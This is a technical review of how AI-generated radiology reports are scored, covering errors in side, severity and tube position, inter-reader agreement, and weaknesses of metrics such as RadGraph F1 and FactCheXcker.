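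Some side errors remain in the signed report. Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital that looked for reports whose sections gave different sides. The researchers judged about half of the errors clinically important, and most went uncorrected.

Side errors in the reference reports also affect the scoring of generators. If 1.2% of the 2,347 reference reports in the MIMIC-CXR test set had the wrong side, a generated report with the correct side would appear wrong in about 28 cases. This matters only for a generator whose own side errors are nearly as rare.

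### Changing the order of the images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can change their answer about the side when nothing about the patient has changed. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients with tumors. Each scan was a series of slices, typically about 20. The models had to name the tumor type and say whether the tumor was on the left, the right or both sides, or that they could not tell. The researchers then repeated the test with the slices in reverse order but not mirrored, so the tumor stayed on the same side of every image.

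GPT-5.4 switched between left and right in 20.5% of cases on T2-weighted scans, a type of MRI in which fluid looks bright, and in 15.1% of cases on scans taken after an injection of contrast dye. Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched sides on the T2-weighted scans and did so in 2.2% of cases on the contrast scans. Rewording the instructions while keeping the slices in their original order made GPT-5.4 switch sides in 9.1% of the T2-weighted cases.

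The highest rate in the study was 28.6%, for Google's medical model MedGemma when the researchers shuffled the contrast scans. The percentages reported for that model and scan type all fit a total of 28 cases, so 28.6% would be eight patients. MedGemma's more common response to reversed slices was to stop naming a side. It changed its answer to "cannot determine" in more than half of cases.

These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that always answered "left" would never switch, however often it was wrong. But when a model gives opposite sides for the same scan, at least one answer must be wrong, so GPT-5.4's error rate on T2-weighted scans, averaged across the two slice orders, was at least 10%. The study does not show how much higher it was. The result may not apply to chest X-ray generators, which usually receive only one or two images per exam rather than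 a long series of slices.

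## Errors of size and severity

Size is a measurement of the finding, as in "an 8 mm nodule." Severity is the radiologist's description of its degree, as in "a small pleural effusion." Neither phrase gives the clinical significance, which is how much the finding matters for the patient's care. Size, severity and clinical significance tend to rise together, but not always. For example, a tension pneumothorax needs immediate treatment even if the report correctly calls it small, because air keeps entering the space around the lung and can't get out, so pressure builds on the heart and the other lung.

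*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a metric that uses a language model to compare reports, sorts findings into four levels of clinical significance. The last column below assigns these levels based on the paper's examples.

| Finding | Measured size | Severity | Clinical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| small tension pneumothorax | not given | small | urgent |
| moderate pleural effusion | not given | moderate | actionable, not urgent |
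| 8 mm lung nodule | 8 mm | not given | actionable, not urgent |
| marked degenerative changes in the spine | not given | marked | expected or benign |

Significance also depends on the patient. Baharoon and colleagues treat calcium in the aortic wall as expected at age 75 but possibly worth acting on at 25. They call their weighting "severity-aware," although the weights are based on clinical significance.

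### Words without fixed boundaries

Side is easier to score than severity because it has few values and nothing lies between left and right. This is probably why, under a prompt for language models in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), findings on opposite sides don't match, while findings of different severity still match but may count as a severity error.

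The terms "small", "moderate" and "large" are ordered but have no agreed cutoffs. In *Deep learning model for pleural effusion detection via active learning and pseudo-labeling* (2024), Chang, Lin and colleagues asked three radiologists to size the effusions on 600 chest X-rays. The researchers left the cutoffs to each radiologist's judgment because no grading system is generally accepted.

"Small" can mean different amounts of fluid. Moy, Levsky and colleagues (2013) developed a sizing rule in *A new, simple method for estimating pleural effusion size on CT scans*, and every effusion classed as small in their analysis held less than 328 mL, according to MDedge's *Two-Step Rule Sizes Up CT Pleural Effusions*. Brockelsby, Ahmed and Gautam set the upper limit for a small effusion at 500 mL in *Pleural effusion size estimation*. Chiao, Hanley and Olazagasti (2015) studied 67 patients with drained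 effusions in *CT volumetric analysis of pleural effusions*. Effusions graded small on the chest X-ray yielded 610 mL on average.

Small, moderate and large effusions on X-ray averaged 610 mL, 1,040 mL and 1,530 mL, but the volumes varied so much that 900 mL is within one standard deviation of all three averages. The study didn't include effusions too small to drain, so 610 mL is probably too high for small effusions in general, but this doesn't explain the overlap between moderate and large effusions.

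Brockelsby and colleagues compared the reported size with the volume drained and judged the size wrong for 41% of X-rays and 57% of CT scans. These rates probably overstate the error. The radiologists may have had different cutoffs in mind from the study's 500 and 1,000 mL. Doctors also stopped some drainages for safety before all the fluid was out, which could make a correct "large" look like an overestimate.

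### How much radiologists disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between readers with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Radiologists agree well on whether an effusion is present. Kappa for this finding was 0.84 to 0.89 between pairs of readers in the study by Chang and colleagues and 0.90 in *CheXthought*. *CheXthought* also reports a kappa of 0.89 for an enlarged heart and 0.71 for edema.

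Readers agree only moderately on the size of a pleural effusion. Moy and colleagues found a kappa of 0.56 when radiology residents, lung specialists and cardiothoracic radiologists graded effusions as small, moderate or large on CT scans of 34 patients. Kappa rose to 0.79 when the readers used a rule that divides the chest into quarters from front to back. Under this rule, fluid confined to the rearmost quarter is small, fluid reaching the second is moderate, and anything beyond that is large. Depth cutoffs of 3 and 10 cm settle borderline cases. The improvement suggests that much of the disagreement had been about what the words meant. The cardiothoracic radiologists already agreed fairly well, so their kappa rose less, from 0.74 to 0.85.

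Radiologists can still disagree about severity when the grades are defined. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* (van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2022), six experienced chest radiologists graded 1,208 X-rays as normal, mild, moderate or severe. The grades had written definitions (mild meant that less than a quarter of the worse lung was affected, severe more than half), and the readers saw examples beforehand. All six agreed on 18% of the images. The highest and lowest grades were one step apart on 59%, two on 21%, and three on 2%, where one radiologist saw normal lungs and another saw severe disease. Agreement was especially low in the middle of the scale. The six were unanimous on only 4% of the images with a median grade of moderate, compared with 26% of those with a median of severe.

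Requiring all six readers to agree is a stricter test than a metric applies, because a metric compares only two reports. But even one radiologist, who graded every image again four months later, gave the same grade only 69% of the time. If a generator graded exactly as this radiologist does, with the same inconsistency, a metric that required an exact match would mark about three in ten of its grades wrong.

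Two other studies report much better agreement, but neither measured it between independent readers. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Interpretation of Bedside Chest Radiographs* (Khader, Han and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists graded 100 X-rays on a structured scale. Each agreed closely with the panel's majority vote (kappa 0.81 to 0.84), but that vote included their own. The study also used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. *Deep Learning to Quantify Pulmonary Edema in Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports a kappa of 0.97 for three residents grading edema, but this was measured after they had discussed the cases and voted.

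Radiologists' measurements can be far more consistent than their wording. In *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, two thoracic radiologists measured the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.972. Radiologists can agree less when they sort what they see into categories. Lung-RADS is a standard system for grading nodules in lung cancer screening, and the grade determines the follow-up. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* found an overall kappa of only 0.44. A thoracic radiologist agreed closely with the specialist hospital (0.82) but not with the smaller hospitals (0.28). Lung-RADS categories depend on more than size, so size may not account for all of the disagreement.

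Radiologists also disagree when they compare two texts without looking at an image. Li and colleagues analyzed the ReXVal dataset, for which six radiologists had counted the errors in candidate reports. For clinically significant severity errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts was between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on the method used to select the candidates. The correlation was higher for false findings (0.32 to 0.55) and about the same for location errors (0.23 to 0.42).

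Even extracting severity from a report is error-prone. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract five attributes of each finding, severity had the lowest average score. The extracted severity matched the radiologists' corrected version for 67% of findings.

### When a difference should count

Several recent metrics classify differences by whether they would change what the doctor does. *RadMatch* (2026) calls a difference major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the candidate is partly right. Baharoon and colleagues use a similar test and do not penalize errors that fail it.

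The criteria for lung nodules are numerical. A size difference is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for nodules of 6 mm or larger. The criteria for severity words are examples instead. The difference between "small" and "large" is significant because it affects urgency, while the difference between "small" and "tiny" is negligible.

Suppose the reference gives a nodule as 5 mm and the candidate gives it as 7 mm. The 2 mm difference is within the tolerance. But if the hospital rescans nodules of 6 mm or more, a common cutoff for solid nodules, the candidate would lead to a scan and the reference would not. Reporting a 7 mm nodule as 5 mm is also within the tolerance and is arguably worse, because a nodule that needs follow-up doesn't get it. Reporting a 12 mm nodule as 17 mm counts as a significant error, even though both sizes would probably lead to the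 same tests.

The tolerance allows for imprecise measurement, but it can't show whether two sizes fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. A metric could check that separately. With a 6 mm cutoff, however, the check would penalize a report that gives 6.1 mm instead of 5.9 mm. No doctor should care about that difference, so the check would need its own tolerance.

Suppose the reference reports a small effusion and three candidates call it tiny, moderate and large. Under the CRIMSON rule, "tiny" is harmless and "large" is a significant error. The published examples don't show how to classify "moderate," even though radiologists disagree most often about neighboring grades. Whether "moderate" is a serious error depends on the amount of fluid. MDedge cites American Thoracic Society guidance that a malignant effusion less than 1 cm thick, on an X-ray taken with the patient lying on one side, is a relative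 reason not to drain it. Calling such an effusion moderate could encourage a doctor to drain it when the risk isn't worth it. If the effusion is nearer 900 mL, "small" and "moderate" may both be fair descriptions.

The third example is a pneumothorax. *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography* uses 3 cm as the cutoff between small and large, so a 2.9 cm pneumothorax is small and a 3.1 cm one is large. The measurements differ by only 2 mm, but Baharoon and colleagues treat the difference between "small" and "large" as significant. If both reports give measurements, it makes sense to compare those first. If they give only the words, a metric can't distinguish this case from one in which the candidate report calls a 1 cm pneumothorax large.

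### Is severity too subjective to penalize?

Radiologists' disagreement about severity is a reason to leave it out of the score. A reference report records one radiologist's wording, and another might have chosen differently. Van Assen and colleagues found that some of their readers tended to grade higher than others, and some lower. A metric that penalizes every difference in severity therefore partly measures whether the generator has picked up the habits of the radiologists who wrote the references.

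This objection is strong for one-grade differences but weak for larger ones. When the radiologist in that study reread the 1,208 images, 30% moved by one grade, but only eight (0.7%) moved by two or more. Different readers disagree by two grades more often than that, but a gap that large is still much less likely to be a matter of judgment and more likely to affect treatment. Li and colleagues class reporting "moderate-to-severe" instead of "severe" heart enlargement as harmless, but reporting an 8 cm mass instead of a 3 cm one as a serious error.

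A metric that penalizes only severity errors of more than one grade is easy to exploit, because most findings are mild. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) describes 215,381 X-rays from intensive care, with most findings graded as absent, questionable, mild, moderate or severe. Radiologists graded 139,264 left effusions as at least questionable. Of these, 67% were mild and 0.3% were severe. A program that called every one of them mild would be at most one grade off in 99.7% of cases without having learned anything about severity. The metric would also not penalize a generator that consistently graded one step too low.

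A program that always answers "mild" gets a weighted kappa of 0, because a constant answer does no better than chance. Researchers could detect a consistent bias by comparing the average grade in the candidate reports with the average in the reference reports. Over a whole test set, individual disagreements would largely cancel out, leaving the bias.

Partial credit still requires a decision about how far apart the grades are. If the five grades have numbers from 0 (absent) to 4 (severe), the simplest rule for a candidate grade $g$ and a reference grade $h$ is

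$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{|g - h|}{4}.$$

"Mild" for a moderate effusion gets 0.75, and "mild" for a severe one gets 0.5. An exact-match rule gives both of them 0.

Truhn and colleagues likewise assume equal steps between grades. This may be roughly right for effusions on X-ray, where Chiao and colleagues report that the average volume rises by 430 mL from small to moderate and by 490 mL from moderate to large. On CT the steps are less even, at 360 and 600 mL. Equal steps make less sense at the bottom of the scale, where going from absent to questionable changes whether the finding may be there.

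### Reports that leave out the severity

If the reference has "moderate right pleural effusion" and the candidate has only "right pleural effusion," the candidate is less informative but not wrong under the rule used above for side. Jiang and colleagues' metric, however, records severity as severe, moderate, mild, mixed or not given, and requires an exact match. It therefore penalizes leaving out the grade as much as calling a mild effusion severe.

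The score for a missing grade determines when a generator should state an uncertain one. Suppose a correct grade scores 1, a wrong grade scores 0 and a missing grade scores $s$. Stating a grade that has probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected score when $p > s$. With $s = 0$, as in exact matching, this is true of any guess that has a chance of being correct. With $s = 1$, a generator can get full marks by never giving a severity. In the data from Truhn and colleagues, always guessing "mild" for a left effusion would be right 67% of the time, so $s$ would have to be above 0.67 to discourage it, which is a lot of credit for an omission. Keeping $s = 0$ and subtracting points for wrong grades could also discourage it, but the deduction would have to be about two points per error.

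A single value of $s$ is also too crude, because some omissions matter much more than others. To test metrics, Li and colleagues wrote ten report pairs in which an omission involving severity was clinically serious and ten in which it was harmless. Omitting "small" from "small effusion" probably changes little, but omitting "large" could delay drainage. Omitting "tension" from "small tension pneumothorax" is more dangerous than either, and a check of severity words alone would miss it because "small" remains.

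Sometimes the candidate report gives a severity and the reference report doesn't. *RadMatch* counts extra detail as an error only if it adds a clinical claim, such as a complication. It would therefore not normally penalize a candidate for adding "moderate" to an effusion, whether or not the image supports that grade.

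## Errors about the position of tubes and lines

Doctors order many chest X-rays to check whether a tube is in the right place. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) reprints a MIMIC-CXR report whose Indication mentions intubation (placing a breathing tube) and ends with the word "position." The radiologist reported that the tip was about 3.7 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides, and that the lungs were clear. A correct labeler would mark Support Devices positive for this report, and would also do so if the report said the tube was in the esophagus.

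The position of tubes and lines is the clearest example of important information that a finding label leaves out. A positive label for Pleural Effusion at least records something the doctor may not have known. The staff who inserted a breathing tube already know it is there and need the report for its position.

The label is also easy to score well on because it is positive for 56.4% of the Stanford exams. A generator that reported a device for every exam would get an F1 of 0.72 without using the images.

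### Where the tips belong

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) worked with radiologists to list the possible tip positions of common tubes and lines (catheters in blood vessels) and classify each as correct or incorrect. The table includes three devices from their list and adds some common dangers.

| Device | Correct tip position | Some incorrect positions | Dangers |
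|---|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal (breathing) tube | 2 to 7 cm above the carina | left or right main bronchus; esophagus; above the top of the chest | air reaches only one lung, or neither; the tube slips out |
| Nasogastric (feeding) tube | in the stomach or beyond it, or out of view below the diaphragm | esophagus; windpipe or bronchus; space around the lung | liquid food enters the airways or the chest cavity |
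| Central line, for giving drugs near the heart | superior vena cava (the large vein above the heart), its junction with the right atrium, or slightly inside the atrium | a vein in the neck or arm; an artery; outside the vessels; too deep in the atrium | drugs damage a small vein or leak into tissue; the tip disturbs the heartbeat |

The correct position for a feeding tube or central line is a named part of the body. For a breathing tube, the correct position is a range in centimeters, so radiologists usually measure it. Sharma and colleagues use 2 to 7 cm, while *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 3 to 7 cm, based on a 1976 study. A tip at 2.5 cm is misplaced only under the second range.

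A two-way classification also doesn't show urgency. A breathing tube 7.5 cm above the carina and one in the esophagus are both "incorrect," but only the one in the esophagus fails to deliver air to the lungs.

### Presence, distance and placement

Heiman and colleagues divide a report's description of a breathing tube into three parts. Presence is whether the report mentions a tube. Measurement is the distance from the tube's tip to the carina. Placement is whether the report concludes from that distance that the tube is correctly positioned. A candidate report can get any one part right and another wrong, as these invented pairs show.

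| Reference tip | Candidate tip | Distance error | Placement, 3–7 cm rule | Placement, 2–7 cm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cm | 6.5 cm | 3.0 cm | both correct | both correct |
| 2.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 1.0 cm | reports disagree | both correct |
| 1 cm | 9 cm | 8.0 cm | both incorrect | both incorrect |

The Support Devices label is positive for both reports in every row. The first row has a large distance error that probably wouldn't change the patient's care. The second has a smaller error that might, depending on the rule. The third is the worst, because a tube at 1 cm needs pulling back and a tube at 9 cm needs pushing in, yet the reports agree on a score that compares only "correct" with "incorrect", since both positions are incorrect. It makes sense to report both the distance error and the placement, and to separate "too high" from "too low."

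### A distance without a scale

Bannur and colleagues compared the radiologist's report with drafts from two generators, their own MAIRA-2 and Google's Med-Gemini, for the exam ordered to check the tube's position. The tip was 3.7 cm above the carina in the radiologist's report and 4.5 cm above it in both drafts. The reviewing radiologists judged the two drafts clinically equivalent, which is reasonable because both distances are acceptable.

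Bannur and colleagues nevertheless call the 4.5 cm a hallucination. They argue that neither model could plausibly predict the right distance because neither had "information on scale." MAIRA-2 receives each image at 518 by 518 pixels, with no indication of how much of the body a pixel covers. If the tip were 50 pixels above the carina, the distance would be 3.5 cm at 0.7 mm per pixel but 4.5 cm at 0.9 mm per pixel, so the pixels alone don't determine the distance.

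This argument is strong against a figure given to the nearest millimeter, but weaker against a rough estimate. The vertebrae and windpipe visible in the image have fairly typical sizes, so a model could in principle use them to judge scale. A low average error wouldn't prove that it does, because if most tips lie between 3 and 6 cm, a generator that always wrote "4.5 cm" would usually be within 1.5 cm of the truth. Two different models produced the same wrong number, which is consistent with both having learned a typical value, though one example can't show that.

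An invented distance could mislead even when the placement is right. If a doctor trusts a draft that puts the tube tip 4.5 cm above the carina and the next day's radiologist measures 3.7 cm, the tube will seem to have slipped down 8 mm when it hasn't moved.

### Measuring the tube with a separate program

FactCheXcker, the system built by Heiman and colleagues, gets the missing scale from the image file. It takes a finished draft from any generator and corrects the measurements in three steps:

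1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the draft and lists what needs measuring, such as the distance between the breathing tube and the carina.
2. A language model writes a short program to answer each query, using a fixed set of functions. One function checks whether a tube is in the image. Another finds the coordinates of the tip and the carina, and a third converts the distance between them into centimeters.
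3. GPT-4o mini puts the new distance into the draft, or deletes the mention if the program found no tube. A fixed rule then classifies the placement as correct if the distance is between 3 and 7 cm.

The conversion uses the pixel spacing stored with the image, adjusted for any resizing. If the tip and carina are $\Delta x$ pixels apart horizontally and $\Delta y$ vertically, and each pixel covers $s$ centimeters, the distance is

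$$d = s\sqrt{(\Delta x)^2 + (\Delta y)^2}.$$

With $s$ = 0.014 cm and a tip 300 pixels directly above the carina, $d$ is 4.2 cm. Step 3 uses a fixed rule because GPT-4o mini could not reliably tell whether a number was above or below a threshold.

Heiman and colleagues applied the system to drafts from 11 generators for the MIMIC-CXR test set. Their version of that set has 2,288 exams, and the reference reports for 182 of them mention a breathing tube. In 45 of those reports, no distance was given, so a radiologist marked the tube's tip and the carina on the image. The table shows results before and after correction for five generators and the average of all 11.

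| Generator | Average distance error (cm) | Presence precision | Placement precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 1.43 → 0.99 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.76 → 0.91 |
| RaDialog | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | 3.82 → 0.89 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.88 |
| GPT-4V | 2.35 → 0.39 | 0.20 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RadFM | 0.65 → 1.04 | 0.28 → 0.47 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Average of all 11 | 1.93 → 0.82 | 0.49 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.94 |

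The average distance error fell by 58%. The paper's headline figure is a 135% improvement, which comes from dividing the reduction by the new error instead of the old one. If a draft mentions a tube without giving a distance, the distance counts as 0 cm, so omitting it for a tip at 4 cm produces a 4 cm error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filling in missing distances, especially for generators with very large initial errors.

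The corrected error is about as low as this method can go, because the corrected distance mostly reflects the accuracy of the program that locates the tip and carina, whichever generator wrote the draft. On its own, that program was off by 0.94 cm on average in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and by 12.15 cm in the worst case. An error of nearly 1 cm is tolerable for a tip in the middle of the 3–7 cm range, but it could easily make a tip at 2.5 cm appear to be within that range.

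RadFM is the only generator whose distance error increased. It also had the smallest initial error, but it detected tubes poorly. Heiman and colleagues also report the distance error divided by the F1 for presence, and RadFM's result of 8.12 implies an F1 of only 0.08. Its distance error is therefore very weak evidence of how well it reports tubes.

Placement precision is easy to misread because the scoring treats a draft that mentions a tube without giving its position as reporting correct placement. GPT-4V had a placement precision of 1.00 before any correction, even though 77.5% of its distances were wrong by more than 1.5 cm. After correction, that share fell to 22.5%.

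The presence check is the system's other weak point. It finds 99% of the tubes mentioned in reference reports, but in 43% of the images where it detects a tube, the reference report mentions none. The system therefore leaves many of the drafts' false mentions in place. It also edits a draft only if the draft mentions a tube, so it can't fix an omission. Running it on every image recovered some omitted tubes but added many false mentions.

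Radiologists reviewed 20 failures. In 12, the program had identified another tube as the breathing tube. In seven, haze hid the carina, and in one the image was rotated. The method is likely to fail most often in intensive care patients, who need it most, because they often have several tubes and hazy lungs.

### Scoring nine kinds of device

Sharma and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, cover many more devices but don't measure distances on the image. Their generator, MAIRA-X, builds on MAIRA-2 and was trained on 3.1 million Mayo Clinic exams. It takes the current images along with the previous image and report, so it can describe a line as new, moved or unchanged. To handle devices better, the researchers shrank the images instead of cropping them, which keeps tips near the edge in view, and used exams with misplaced devices twice as often in training.

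They also developed RAD-LT-EVAL, a set of measures that compares the text of the candidate and reference reports. GPT-4o first identifies which of nine kinds of device each report mentions. For each device, it then extracts the side, the tip position, any change since the last exam and the placement. It uses the list of correct and incorrect positions to link the tip position to the placement. On 115 reports structured by hand, this extraction reached an F1 of 0.94 for the type of device, 0.91 for the tip position and 0.92 for the placement.

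The measures then score the type and number of devices and, for devices that appear in both reports, the change and placement. The table gives macro F1 scores, out of 100, on 40,000 Mayo Clinic test exams.

| Measure | MAIRA-2 | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Type of device | 62.4 | 80.3 |
| Change since last exam | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| Placement | 70.9 | 79.6 |
| Incorrect placement only | 23.9 | 41.3 |

MAIRA-X is clearly better on every row, but MAIRA-2 was not trained on Mayo Clinic reports, so some of the difference probably comes from MAIRA-X's familiarity with the hospital's patients and style. The last row matters most and is by far the weakest. A generator would score about 41.3 if it caught 41% of the misplaced devices and 41% of its warnings were right. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the rarity of misplaced devices, which make up only 8.4% of the devices in their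 data. In a later version of the paper, they advise radiologists to check every placement in a draft against the image.

Even this score may be too high, because it covers only devices mentioned in both reports. If the draft omits a misplaced feeding tube, the omission lowers the score for device type but not for placement.

The measures also lose some of the detail that GPT-4o extracts. All breathing-tube tips between 2 and 7 cm fall into one category, so 2.1 and 6.9 cm count as agreement. This tolerance is sensible for treatment, but it prevents the measures from detecting an invented distance within the range. None of the published scores covers side or exact tip position. If the reference report places a breathing tube in the esophagus and the candidate report places it in the right main bronchus, they count as agreeing because both placements are incorrect.

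Radiologists don't always agree on where the tip of a line is. Sharma and colleagues asked three radiologists to review a draft that placed the tip of a new central line in the upper superior vena cava, which is a correct position for it. One changed the location to the right brachiocephalic vein, another wrote that the line looped into a vein in the neck, and the third changed nothing. Two of the three considered the line misplaced, so the draft's score against a single reference report would depend on which radiologist wrote that report.

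### Asking whether each device is misplaced

*CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that first lists the tubes, lines and other devices it detects in the image. The model then gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each device on whether its placement is abnormal. If any answer is yes, the whole exam counts as abnormal.

CARE-X can answer the second question in words or with a small classifier attached to the language model. The classifier produces a probability, so a hospital can lower the threshold to catch more misplaced devices, though this also produces more false alarms. GPT-5.1 extracted most of the training answers from radiologists' reports, recording each device and whether its placement was normal. CARE-X's reinforcement learning did not include this task.

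The placement test used 560 images from RANZCR, a public collection of X-rays with breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal placements that a model detects, and specificity is the share of normal placements that it labels normal.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CheXOne | 0.180 | 0.960 |
| MedGemma | 0.614 | 0.383 |
| CARE-X, answering in words | 0.658 | 0.622 |
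| CARE-X, classifier | 0.783 | 0.639 |

The classifier has the best balance, but CARE-X had trained on 25,368 other images from the same collection. A fairer test used 1,047 X-rays from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. CARE-X had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.86 for detecting whether any device was present. CheXOne reported a device in every image, so its sensitivity was 1.00 and its specificity was 0.00.

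Detecting abnormal placement was harder. Of the 869 X-rays with devices, only 38 showed an abnormal placement. The published likelihood ratios imply that CARE-X had a sensitivity of about 0.66 at a specificity of 0.77. It would therefore have detected about 25 of the 38 and raised about 191 false alarms, so only about one warning in nine would have been correct. These figures may be optimistic, because Ranjit and colleagues chose the threshold using the same X-rays. They checked their thresholds for four other conditions on held-out images but had too few misplaced devices to do so for placement.

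A yes-or-no answer also doesn't tell the doctor which way to move the tube. The paper includes a tool that measures the heart, the aorta and the central part of the chest, but not tubes. A different model, Qwen3-VL-4B, requests a measurement, a program calculates it from outlines of the organs, and the model uses the result in its answer. For an enlarged heart, this raised F1 from 74.6 to 96.0 out of 100. On 122 X-rays from patients whose enlargement or other abnormality a CT scan had confirmed, the model recognized 94.3% with the tool and at most 83.6% without it. That test included no healthy patients, so it can't show how many false alarms the tool would cause.

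The tool avoids the problem of scale because it relies on ratios and angles. Take the cardiothoracic ratio. If the heart is $w_h$ pixels wide, the chest is $w_c$ pixels wide and each pixel covers $s$ centimeters, then

$$\frac{s\,w_h}{s\,w_c} = \frac{w_h}{w_c},$$

and the unknown scale cancels out. The distance from a breathing tube to the carina has nothing to cancel it. Extending the tool to breathing tubes would require the pixel spacing that FactCheXcker uses, or a rule that expresses the safe range as a proportion of something else in the image.

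## Metrics that extract entities or attributes from both reports

Label F1 misses a wrong side because the labels don't record sides. For example, the candidate "moderate left pleural effusion" gets a perfect label F1 against the reference "moderate right pleural effusion." Several metrics try to fix this by extracting more from both reports before comparing them, but their penalties for a wrong side vary a lot.

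### RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 compares the medical words in the two reports and the links between those words. It uses a markup scheme for chest X-ray reports that *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced. The scheme labels each entity, a word or short phrase, as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation is an arrow from one entity to another. "Modify" means that the first entity describes the second, "Located At" links an observation to a body part, and "Suggestive Of" links an observation to something inferred from it, as an opacity may suggest an infection.

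Jain and colleagues trained a neural network to label entities and relations in radiology reports, using 500 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. On 50 test reports from MIMIC-CXR, the network reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations. On 50 reports from Stanford, it reached 0.91 and 0.73. Relations were also hard for the radiologists, whose benchmark on the Stanford reports was only 0.745.

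Under this scheme, the example pair has four entities in each report.

| Entity | Label | Outgoing relation |
|---|---|---|
| moderate | observation, definitely present | modifies "effusion" |
| right (candidate: left) | anatomy | modifies "pleural" |
| pleural | anatomy | none |
| effusion | observation, definitely present | located at "pleural" |

The scheme labels "right" as anatomy because it gives words that describe a body part the same label as the body part itself. It has no separate label for sides.

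Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned this markup into three F1 scores, which they designed as rewards for reinforcement learning. The software package RadEval calls them simple, partial and complete:

- In the simple variant, an entity matches if the other report contains the same word with the same label.
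- In the partial variant, the two reports must also agree on whether the entity has an outgoing relation.
- In the complete variant, the relation must also have the same type and end at the same word.

All three variants give the example pair 0.75. Three of the four entities match, so precision and recall are both 3/4. The complete variant is no stricter here because no arrow ends at "right," so changing that word affects only its own entry. Replacing "effusion" with "thickening" would also give a simple score of 0.75, but the complete score would fall to 0.5 because "moderate" would now modify a different word.

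The complete variant does help when a candidate swaps the sides of two findings. For example, the reference might have "right pleural effusion, left lung opacity" and the candidate "left pleural effusion, right lung opacity." Both reports contain the same six words with the same labels, and the same words have outgoing relations, so the simple and partial scores are 1. The complete variant also compares what each word modifies. "Right" and "left" modify the wrong body parts in the candidate, so only four of the six entries match and the score is 0.67.

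All entities have equal weight. If the reference is "right pleural effusion," the simple score is 0.67 for both "left pleural effusion" and "no right pleural effusion," even though the second negates the finding. "Pleural effusion," which omits the side, gets 0.8 because both of its entities are correct and only one is missing. It is sensible to score an omitted side higher than a wrong one, because the omission is usually less dangerous.

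Harmless rewording can lower a score more than a wrong side does. The RadEval documentation includes an example with two pairs of reports, which average 0.72 in the simple variant and 0.61 in the other two. One pair is identical and must score 1, so the other scores about 0.44 and 0.22. That pair loses most of its points to wording that a radiologist would accept. The candidate has "mildly enlarged cardiac silhouette" where the reference has "mild cardiomegaly," and "bibasilar" where the reference has "basilar." It also omits that the effusions are bilateral.

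Papers use different versions of RadGraph F1. Some average an entity F1 and a relation F1. The example pair scores 0.75 for entities and 0.67 for relations, so its average is about 0.71.

### Dilution in longer reports

If both reports have $n$ different entities and disagree only about one side, the simple score is

$$F_1 = \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

One wrong entity lowers the score to 0.75 in a report with four entities but only to 0.95 in a report with twenty. The error is equally serious in both, but it makes up a smaller share of the longer report.

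Real reports often contain more than twenty entities. The network of Jain and colleagues extracted 6,161,934 entities from 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports, or about 28 per report. At that length, an otherwise correct report with one wrong side would score 0.96.

Repeated words can hide the error further, because Delbrouck and colleagues count each combination of word and label only once per report. Suppose the reference has twenty different entities, including "left" in another sentence. Changing "right" to "left" then leaves the candidate with one entity fewer but no wrong ones, and the simple score is 0.97. If "right" also occurs elsewhere in both reports, their entities still match and the score is 1. The complete variant avoids this problem as long as the side words modify different body parts.

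A score of 0.95 for nineteen correct entities out of twenty is fair if the aim is to measure how much of a report is correct, but a doctor may act on the one entity that is wrong.

Dilution also makes side errors hard to see in a generator's average score. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.271 for ARIVE, 0.270 for PriorRG and 0.214 for MAIRA-2. With 28 entities in each report, changing one correct side to a wrong one lowers the score by about 0.036. Making this error in every fifth report would lower a generator's average by only 0.007, which is more than the gap between ARIVE and PriorRG but far less than the gap between either of them and MAIRA-2. RadGraph F1 could therefore easily rank a generator that often confuses left and right above one that rarely does.

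One way to avoid dilution is to score only the relevant part of the graph. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) also computes a laterality-specific RadGraph F1, restricted to the part attached to "left" and "right." Correct statements about the heart or a breathing tube then can't raise the score. If such a score counted only the side words and their relations, the example pair would get 0. But it would still mix laterality errors with omissions, because omitting the right effusion would also remove the word "right."

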